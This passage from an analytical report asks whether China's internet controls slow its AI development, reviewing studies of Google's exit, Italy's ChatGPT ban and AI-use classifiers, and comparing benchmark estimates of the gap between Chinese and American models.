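Other economists have used Google's 2010 exit to study different outcomes. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2020), in *Panda Games*, found that companies with foreign operations published rosier annual reports after Google left, which suggests that investors found it harder to check what they read. Li, Ding and Jia (2024), in *Information accessibility and export quality*, found that the quality of Chinese exports fell. These results make it more plausible that losing Google did harm, but they aren't independent of Kong and colleagues' result, because another change around 2010 that hurt internationally minded companies could have distorted all three.

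Google's 2010 exit is also an imperfect test of China's own controls because the company closed the site itself. Only Zheng and Wang measured a block that the Great Firewall imposed.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy. Access returned four weeks later. Programmers elsewhere in the European Union kept access throughout, so two teams of researchers used public GitHub activity to compare them with programmers in Italy.

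Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France around the time of Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, Italians became about half as likely to publish a release (a version of a program ready for others to use) for two working days, then recovered. Google searches for VPNs jumped in Italy, and the use of Tor bridges, which are hidden entry points to an anonymous network, rose by about 9 per cent that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers had lost time looking for ways round the ban.

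That halving was weak evidence because only about 2.4 per cent of these users publish a release on a given day, and broader measures of activity didn't change significantly. Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. The ban had no significant effect on overall output in the four working days they studied after it began, although Italians closed fewer issues, which are reports of bugs and other tasks.

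Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days without it, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The authors think ChatGPT may have been giving these programmers faulty code that took a long time to fix. They cite a test in which 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong.

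*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The study followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and found that the ban reduced Italians' output by 6.4 per cent. Output fell by 15.2 per cent among the newest quarter of users but did not change significantly among more experienced developers. Italians also took up 8.4 per cent fewer new programming languages during the ban, though this result is weakly significant.

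The length of the study period can't fully explain why the two studies differ. Bonabi and colleagues say that a few days is too short to capture how software development works, but they estimate that output fell by 7.9 per cent in the first week of the ban, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall fall in the same week. The teams chose different comparison countries, and only Bonabi and colleagues matched Italian users with similar users abroad. Bonabi and colleagues also counted the work users did, while Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether users did any work on a given day. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky report much the same pattern when they use counts. The dispute over beginners is therefore unresolved. For the average programmer, the evidence suggests a loss of between zero and several per cent.

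ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy banned it, and Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types. Coding agents now do much more of a programmer's work, so losing all of them would presumably do a programmer in China more harm. But a programmer in China who loses Claude can switch to Qwen, while Italians had no comparable domestic model.

### Use where ChatGPT is unavailable

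Another approach measures how much people use a tool they aren't supposed to have. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for signs of ChatGPT in the abstracts of scientific preprints, papers that researchers post online before publication. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of older abstracts and trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions, partly by words that ChatGPT overused, such as "delve".

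By August 2023, the classifier flagged about 22 per cent of preprints from China and 11 per cent of those from countries where OpenAI offered ChatGPT. Baidu released its Ernie Bot to the general public only at the end of that month, so Chinese models probably don't explain the gap. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Use then grew faster in China despite the block on ChatGPT's website in March 2023, probably because people could buy accounts and relayed access.

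Researchers whose first language isn't English have more reason to ask for help with an English abstract, so higher use where ChatGPT was unavailable doesn't show that the restrictions increased use. Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing only Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and use was still 2.2 percentage points higher where ChatGPT was unavailable. But Chinese researchers may want the help more than Japanese or Korean researchers do, and might have used ChatGPT even more if they could have opened it freely. The classifier also can't detect uses other than writing, such as planning an experiment or analysing data.

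The ranking is reversed for computer code. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions (small, self-contained pieces of a program). They applied it to public GitHub code from all the American contributors they could identify and from samples of 2,000 programmers in each of five other countries.

| Country | Python functions written by AI, December 2024 | Did OpenAI serve it? |
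|---|---|---|
| United States | 30.1% | Yes |
| Germany | 24.3% | Yes |
| France | 23.2% | Yes |
| India | 21.6% | Yes |
| Russia | 15.4% | No |
| China | 11.7% | No |

The two countries that OpenAI didn't serve had the lowest measured use, which suggests that restrictions reduce use. But Daniotti and colleagues warn that their figure for China may be inaccurate because many Chinese programmers use Gitee instead of GitHub. Those who publish on GitHub may not be typical. The classifier may also be worse at recognising code from Chinese models, depending on which models' code it was trained on.

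Even if the figure is right, the effect on output may be small. Daniotti and colleagues estimate that a programmer who goes from no AI use to the American level makes 2.4 per cent more commits (saved changes to code). If that relationship is linear and also holds in China, raising China's share to the American level would add about 1.5 per cent to commits there. They consider their estimate conservative, and using the average of three other studies they cite would give about 5 per cent. All these figures are for tools from 2024 or earlier.

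### Students with free VPNs

People gain little from access they don't use. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this by giving university students in Beijing free tools for getting round the Great Firewall and tracking them for 18 months. The experiment ran from 2015 to 2017, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. Accounts of its size range from 1,400 to 1,800 students. Because the researchers assigned the tools at random, differences between the groups are much easier to interpret than those in the natural experiments.

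Free access alone didn't lead students to seek out politically sensitive information. The researchers also spent a few months encouraging some students to visit foreign news sites, and those students kept reading them afterwards. The American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019) describes a small group who read in the New York Times about the 50th anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, which Chinese media barely covered. After the experiment, 23 per cent of the newly exposed students paid $4.50 a month to keep their access, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes circumvention software.

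These results concern news, and an engineer looking for a particular dataset doesn't need encouragement to download it. They are still relevant to AI because people may not look for useful things they have never come across. A student who has only ever used ModelScope may not think of paying for a VPN to browse Hugging Face.

People behave differently when a block takes away something they already use. When China suddenly banned Instagram, many users turned to circumvention tools, according to research by Hobbs and Roberts that Kreitmeir and Raschky cite.

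### Companies that avoid foreign AI

Companies may also choose not to use foreign models they could access. CUHK Business School's *When data security drives AI preference* describes research by economists at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Fudan University. They examined more than 28,000 exchanges between Chinese listed companies and their investors, posted from January 2022 to June 2025 on websites where investors can question companies.

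Many companies were slow to adopt AI until DeepSeek's models drew wide attention in early 2025, then adopted it quickly. Companies whose annual reports used more data-related terms were more reluctant to adopt foreign models and keener on domestic ones. Those that did use foreign models tended to limit them to low-risk work such as translation and customer service. Share prices rose significantly when companies announced that they were adopting AI, but stayed flat or did worse when the AI was foreign.

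The researchers attribute the reluctance to data security, including the risk of breaking China's data laws, and say that cost was not the problem. This is plausible, but the exchanges are public, and a company has good reason to tell investors and regulators that it prefers Chinese AI, whatever its programmers use. DeepSeek's models, unlike ChatGPT's, are also open-weight, so companies could keep their data in-house. They might have been just as willing to run an American model in-house.

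If the researchers are right, the data rules delayed adoption at some companies by up to two years, from ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 to DeepSeek's rise. Measurements of network blocking would not capture this delay, because a company that doesn't try to open ChatGPT isn't blocked.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What people lost or lacked | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and Wang | Google, from 2014 | Inventors | Value of inventions down 8% |
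| Kong and colleagues | Google's Chinese search service | Companies using foreign knowledge | Large, lasting fall in patents |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | ChatGPT, first days of ban | Programmers | No overall change; beginners did better |
| Bonabi and colleagues | ChatGPT, four weeks | Programmers | Output down 6.4%; beginners did worse |
| Bao and colleagues | Official access to ChatGPT | Scientists | More use than elsewhere |
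| Daniotti and colleagues | Official access to several AI tools | Programmers | Less use in China than elsewhere |

Apart from the dispute between the two Italian studies, these results can be reconciled. People who lose ChatGPT know what they are missing and can look for a way to get it back, while those who lose a search engine don't know which documents they would have found. An inventor who never hears of a useful technique in another field has no reason to set up a VPN to read about it, so the loss can last for years.

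The amount of access each task needs may also help explain why China came out ahead of other countries in using AI for abstracts but behind them in using it for code. A scientist can polish an abstract in a few minutes, a few times a year, and can put up with a slow VPN or a borrowed account. A programmer who relies on AI all day needs a steady connection and usually an employer's permission.

Employers are less willing than individuals to break the rules because they have more to lose. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that restrictions on AI tools do little to stop individuals but may have more effect on programming inside companies, and the Hong Kong research is consistent with this. Use could therefore be high among scientists but low in banks or hospitals.

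The studies also cover very different lengths of time. The first days of a ban show how long people take to find an alternative, and many Italians seem to have found one quickly. A four-week ban can't show whether programmers would have fallen behind over several years. Zheng and Wang could observe slower effects because China never lifted its block on Google.

### What carries over to a leading AI lab

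The Google studies probably overstate how much a lab like Alibaba's or ByteDance's loses from blocked websites. Both studies found smaller losses among those who could learn about foreign work through collaborators or other sources. A leading lab has leased lines, foreign offices and staff who have worked or studied abroad. A small start-up with an unreliable VPN is more like the inventors and companies that lost most.

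Losing contact with foreign researchers may do more harm to highly productive researchers. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) studied the China Initiative, a 2018 American policy that made joint research with China harder. They compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans with others who had worked with Europeans, and estimated that the policy cut the first group's yearly citations by 6 per cent. The loss was greater for highly productive researchers in fields that the United States dominated. Beijing's own advice to leading AI researchers not to visit the United States could do similar harm.

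Patents are a poor measure of progress in AI models. A lab can greatly improve a model by cleaning its training data or finding better training settings, and keep that work secret. In the United States, large companies such as IBM, Microsoft and Google dominate AI patenting, according to VoxChina's *AI Patents in the United States and China*, but IBM's place on that list is weak evidence of how good its models are. There is no sound way to convert an 8 per cent fall in the value of patents into a lower benchmark score or a delay in months.

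A model repository also differs from a search engine. A mirror can supply a model that an engineer knows by name, but it can't reproduce Google, which is valuable because it answers new questions. The findings on Google are therefore of little use for estimating the harm from slow downloads. They are more relevant to browsing Hugging Face for unfamiliar models, reading discussions there and searching Google Scholar.

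The results are also old. Philipp Boeing, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, and his co-authors find that those who patent in China have greatly reduced their dependence on foreign knowledge. Chinese language models may now do some of what Google did for inventors, since they were trained on foreign text and can explain unfamiliar fields. But a model can draw only on its training data and what it can look up, and one that searches the web from inside China may be blocked from the same sites as its user.

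Zheng and Wang's explanation applies to AI developers better than their percentage does. AI research is close to science, where they found the larger effect, and useful ideas often come from neighbouring fields. If the Great Firewall leads Chinese researchers to read more narrowly, even a well-connected lab could miss some ideas without noticing, so asking its engineers what they lack wouldn't reveal them.

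## Whether the controls slow China's progress toward general AI

Studies of inventors and programmers can't show how much the controls hinder the labs that build China's best models. The models themselves are another source of evidence, since outsiders can test them and compare them with American models and with what people predicted in 2023.

### The predictions of 2023

In the Zhihu thread about the Hugging Face block, one commenter wrote that China was "strangling our own competitiveness" and that, at least in AI, "we will inevitably be behind", but didn't say how far behind. L-Squared translated the comment, and Matsakis also quoted it.

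Kevin Xu (2023), the former GitHub manager whom the block had shocked, did. He wrote that November that Chinese generative AI would trail the best American technology by two to four years "for a long time, if not forever". He gave three reasons:

- Chinese developers had lost easy access to Hugging Face's datasets. Xu thought the datasets had provoked the block, because some of the most popular contained questions and answers that censors might object to.
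- People in China often write in puns and coded phrases to get past censors, which makes Chinese web text harder for a model to learn from.
- Companies had to register their models with the CAC. Regulators were supposed to answer within 30 working days, but the process reportedly took two to three months.

Xu left out American chip controls, although he agreed that they held China back. He expected the gap to last even if the United States and Europe did nothing, because China had caused all three problems itself.

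The lag has been much shorter than Xu expected. DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model in January 2025. In July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it might rival the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Registration hasn't prevented frequent releases. Xu thought a stream of launches like OpenAI's would be impossible in China, but Moonshot released four models between late January and mid-July 2026.

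In his argument about data, he noted that Meta took 67 per cent of LLaMA's pre-training data from Common Crawl, but he overlooked that Chinese labs could get round the block by downloading Common Crawl too.

But Xu was right that China would stay behind. Epoch AI, an American research group that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States.

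### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI puts the average frontier gap since 2023 at seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each benchmark, Epoch AI estimates a difficulty *D*, the capability a model needs to score 50 per cent, and a slope *a*, which describes how quickly scores rise with capability. A model with capability *C* should then score about

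1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

on that benchmark. Epoch AI chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results together. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks. There is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make the Chinese gap look too small.

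The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, uses some private tests to guard against such tuning. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months. DeepSeek's model scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on public mathematics contests, with 97 per cent against 100 on one of them. But on CAISI's private programming test, which requires a model to rewrite software in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

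CAISI also uses a statistical model to combine its results into overall ratings, which imply that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance. As an American agency, CAISI has an interest in finding American models ahead, but Epoch AI's scores agree closely with its ratings. Both put DeepSeek V4 Pro at about the level of GPT-5, released in August 2025.

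The gap was smaller for the next leading Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model, released in June, as similar overall to GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models' hacking skills, put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

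Kimi K3 still did much worse than American models at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it didn't gain full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in an average of 20.

Some widely reported estimates give the gap between US and Chinese models as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) gives 2.7 per cent, from Stanford University's AI Index. According to Fudan University, this figure compares one Claude model with one Chinese model on Arena, a site where users vote for the answer they prefer. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US*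 (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported around 3 per cent. These percentages can't be converted into months, and users who vote on everyday answers may not notice a difference that matters in a long programming task.

The choice of benchmarks also makes a large difference to the gap when it is measured in months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an Artificial Analysis index that gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems.

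| Source | Chinese model | Estimated gap | What the tests cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available since 2023 | 7 months on average | Many subjects |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | Five subjects, with some private tests |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | Four subjects, with some private tests |
| AISI, reported by Clark | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months | Hacking |
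| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | Mainly agent tasks and coding |

The gap may have grown again since the summer. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of chip export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation.

### Counting the months for Kimi K3

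Epoch AI publishes each model's score and release date, so anyone can work out the gap. Kimi K3 had the highest score of any Chinese model in the 1 September 2026 data.

| Model | Country | Release date | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | United States | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | United States | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | United States | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 |
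| GPT-5.5 Pro | United States | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | United States | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 |

GPT-5.4 Pro was the first American model to reach Kimi K3's level, since GPT-5.3 Codex scored slightly lower. GPT-5.4 Pro came out 133 days before Kimi K3, a gap of 4.4 months.

Kimi K3's score has a 90 per cent confidence interval of 154.7 to 159.7. If its true score is at the bottom of that range, GPT-5.2 Pro had already reached it and the gap is 7.1 months. If it is at the top, GPT-5.5 Pro was the first American model to reach it and the gap is 2.8 months. The American scores are uncertain too, so the range of plausible gaps is wider than 2.8 to 7.1 months.

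The gap is longer when measured from an American model's release until a Chinese model matches its score. By 1 September, almost six months after GPT-5.4 Pro's release, no Chinese model in the data had reached its score.

Kimi K3 was also about five points behind Claude Fable 5. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. If that is still true, Fable 5 could complete tasks about twice as long as those Kimi K3 could.

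Comparing release dates can understate the gap, because American companies may keep their strongest models private for months while they test them. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, offered only to selected organisations in April, would have scored about 161. Moonshot would match that score in late December if the trends of that July continued.

Kimi K3 surprised many people, but thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that its preliminary ECI score was exactly on the trend line for Chinese models.

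### Why the gap isn't the cost of the controls

Chinese labs would probably be behind even with an open internet, because they have much less computing power. According to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14 per cent. A lab with more chips can train larger models and try more ideas at once.

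China's own chips don't fully solve the problem. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, practitioners described Huawei's AI chips as about two generations behind the leading international ones. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) add in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that engineers spend much of their time adapting models to run on the Huawei chips.

Chinese AI developers are also short of money. American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese companies did in 2025, according to an estimate cited in *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) by BOFIT, a Bank of Finland research institute. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* lists limited capital and export controls among the reasons Chinese start-ups lack computing power.

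American region bans may widen the gap by making the best coding tools harder to get. Researchers moving abroad may also widen it, although China accounts for 41 per cent of the top AI papers, according to Caixin Global's summary of the AI Index.

Other factors narrow the gap. Distillation may help Chinese labs catch up, and scaling01 notes that following is easier than leading because the leader has already shown which methods work.

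The observed gap is the net result of all these effects, so China's own controls could delay its labs by more than the whole gap. Suppose that a lack of chips and money delays Chinese labs by eight months, region bans by one and China's controls by two, while distillation and imitation save six. The gap is then five months, and lifting the controls would reduce it to three. If the lack of chips and money instead caused only three months of delay and the controls seven, with the other effects unchanged, the gap would still be five months, but lifting the controls would put China two months ahead.

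These numbers are invented, and real effects can't simply be added together. For example, a lab with too few chips to process the data it already has would gain little from more data.

### Did the gap widen after September 2023?

If losing Hugging Face seriously hurt Chinese labs, they should have fallen further behind American labs after the block became permanent in September 2023. As a rough test, the table uses Epoch AI's scores to compare the leading Chinese model at various dates with American models, by the same method used for Kimi K3.

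| Leading Chinese model | Release | Months behind | Points behind the best American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | September 2023 | At least 6.4 | 13.6 |
| Yi-34B | November 2023 | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 14.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 3.0 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

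The first figure is a minimum because the data leave out models from before 2023, and an early version of GPT-3.5 may already have matched Qwen-14B.

In the nine months after the block, the gap in points fell by about three-quarters, even though the gap in months roughly doubled, which on its own would suggest that the block did harm. The two measures moved in opposite directions because of GPT-4, which was far ahead of everything else when OpenAI released it in March 2023. American labs then made little progress for a year. Chinese models were improving quickly but hadn't yet matched GPT-4, so the gap in months was still measured from its release and grew by a month every month.

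The gap fell to three months once a Chinese model passed GPT-4 in September 2024. It has risen and fallen since, partly because labs release models at irregular intervals. Neither measure shows a lasting increase in the gap after the block.

A large and lasting setback therefore looks unlikely, but a smaller one could easily have gone unnoticed. Chinese labs might, for example, have matched GPT-4 several months sooner if Hugging Face had stayed accessible. There is also almost no record from before the block, because the few Chinese models with earlier scores were small. Washington tightened its chip controls in October 2023, only a month after the site became permanently inaccessible in China, so even if the gap had clearly widened, nobody could have told which government's controls were responsible.

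### Do labs with foreign offices do better?

If open access to foreign websites matters much, labs with large foreign offices should build better models than those without.

The scores don't show that Chinese developers with more staff and money abroad build better models. Alibaba and ByteDance are large multinationals with more of both than any Chinese AI start-up. Yet in August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on the ECI, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 156.4 and DeepSeek's updated V4 Pro scored 155.2. These differences are within the margin of error. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that Chinese labs are now much closer to one another than to American ones. Epoch AI's data doesn't include ByteDance, although the company developed the model that represented China in Stanford's 2.7 per cent comparison.

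This is weak evidence, because no public source lists how many researchers each lab employs abroad or what they do. Big companies also have other advantages, so if Alibaba had been well ahead, the reason could have been its money rather than its foreign offices. The start-ups may also have access to the internet outside the Great Firewall. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese labs still do most of their frontier training on advanced foreign chips, which they reach through partners outside China. Those servers are outside the firewall even if the lab has no office abroad.

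A better test would compare teams inside one company. ByteDance, for example, could check whether its researchers in Singapore adopt new foreign methods sooner than those in Beijing. No such comparison is public.

### How a country with an open internet has done

France is the best available comparison, because its leading AI company, Mistral, builds general-purpose models and has open access to foreign websites.

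In September 2023, the best French and Chinese models were almost level, with Mistral 7B at 111.8 on the ECI and Qwen-14B at 112.6. By July 2024, Mistral was slightly ahead, with Large 2 at 127.5 and the best Chinese model at 125.3. This could mean that the block slowed Chinese labs for a year, but the confidence intervals for those scores overlap considerably.

China overtook France that September and has since pulled well ahead. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 142.5 in April 2026, compared with 151.0 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released a week earlier. A Chinese model had passed Mistral's score nine months before, and an American one 16 months before.

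Open access is not enough to keep a country near the frontier, but France doesn't have China's resources. Alibaba alone plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings, and China has many more engineers. scaling01 argues that Europe as a whole has the money and talent to compete but hasn't seriously tried. The United States is the only country with an open internet and resources on China's scale, and it is ahead for several other reasons too.

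### What Chinese labs name as their main constraint

Heads of Chinese labs complain mostly about access to chips. In an analysis for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, David Feith writes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips the major constraint on their ambitions. Feith favours strict export controls, so these complaints suit his argument, but other accounts are consistent with his.

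Alvin Wang Graylin spoke to people from labs and government at the Shanghai conference and found that export controls and American blacklists had become their main grievance. He ranked their requests to Washington by how often and how strongly they raised them. The top request was to remove Chinese companies from its blacklists, followed by access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, joint investment abroad and an agreement on restraining unfair competition.

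Graylin's list of requests to Washington didn't include access to foreign websites or data, but Washington can't remove the Great Firewall. The closest thing to a complaint about Beijing was a remark, in a discussion of AI safety, that developers found existing government rules burdensome.

Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), a Chinese analysis, puts less emphasis on chips. It attributes the American lead to three advantages: training on real work inside products, data from users around the world, and a more complete range of products built on the models. It predicts that Chinese models will need one to two years to catch up at long, complex programming tasks. It doesn't list the Great Firewall as a cause either, though China's isolation could contribute to Chinese developers' shortage of data from foreign users.

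This silence could mean that the leading labs solved their access problems long ago. But they also have good reason not to criticise the CAC in public, because they need its approval for their products. Johnson7788's popular answer about the Hugging Face block disappeared from Zhihu within weeks. Chip controls are safe to criticise because a foreign government imposed them. Executives have sometimes spoken out about China's own controls, though, as Kai-Fu Lee did when he criticised the GitHub block.

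### The case that the controls are a steady tax

Frontier scores measure only the best model in the country. They don't show whether students gave up on machine learning because downloads kept failing, or whether start-ups never found a useful dataset.

Small losses of time can add up across many users. If one in ten of ModelScope's 25 million users lost an hour a week to blocked sites and broken downloads, China would lose about 125 million hours a year, equal to the work of more than 60,000 full-time engineers. Nobody has measured the actual loss, but one of that size would not show up in any benchmark.

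The controls may also hold back small teams that could become leading labs. Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that China's strength lies in a changing group of dozens of capable labs. Hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before early 2025. If the controls prevent even one such lab from emerging, they may set China back more than all the slow downloads at Alibaba. They may also make new ideas harder to find. After China blocked Google, for example, inventors drew less on unfamiliar fields. This matters more to a lab trying to overtake the frontier, which needs ideas that nobody has yet proved useful, than to one copying it, which can manage with a few well-known papers. On this view, the controls will do more harm as China gets closer to the lead.

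The success of two Chinese start-ups weakens this argument. Moonshot and DeepSeek both began in 2023, the year China blocked ChatGPT and Hugging Face, and within three years they were among the best labs in the country. But they had rich backers and experienced founders, so their success is weak evidence about teams without either. The number of models shown at the Shanghai conference has fallen sharply from more than 100 a year earlier, but fierce competition and a lack of money could explain the drop without the controls.

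### The case that the controls hardly matter, or help

Leading labs can already get most of what the controls restrict, including foreign training text and legal connections abroad. If computing power is their main limit, lifting the controls won't speed them up much. For example, if a lab has to wait three months for enough chips to train its next model, downloading a dataset in an hour instead of a day won't help it finish sooner.

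The controls may also help domestic companies by keeping out foreign competitors. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 155 million weekly users, according to Huxiu, and ByteDance learns from their conversations where its models fail. Some of those people would presumably use ChatGPT if neither China nor OpenAI blocked access. But Graylin found that chatbots and text services earn little in China and that labs increasingly depend on foreign customers for growth, which limits the value of a protected home market.

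The state's power over data can help companies as well as restrict them. One firm told Graylin that it had free access to records covering about 300 million patients a year, which no company could get in the United States or the European Union. This is a major advantage in medical AI but probably a minor one for general-purpose models.

The argument that chips matter more than information depends on chips remaining scarce. At the Shanghai conference, Huawei launched a system that links up to 8,192 of its chips, and Chinese companies are spending heavily on data centres. As computing power becomes easier to get, a lab's progress will depend more on the quality of its data and ideas, and controls that have little effect on it today could begin to slow it down.
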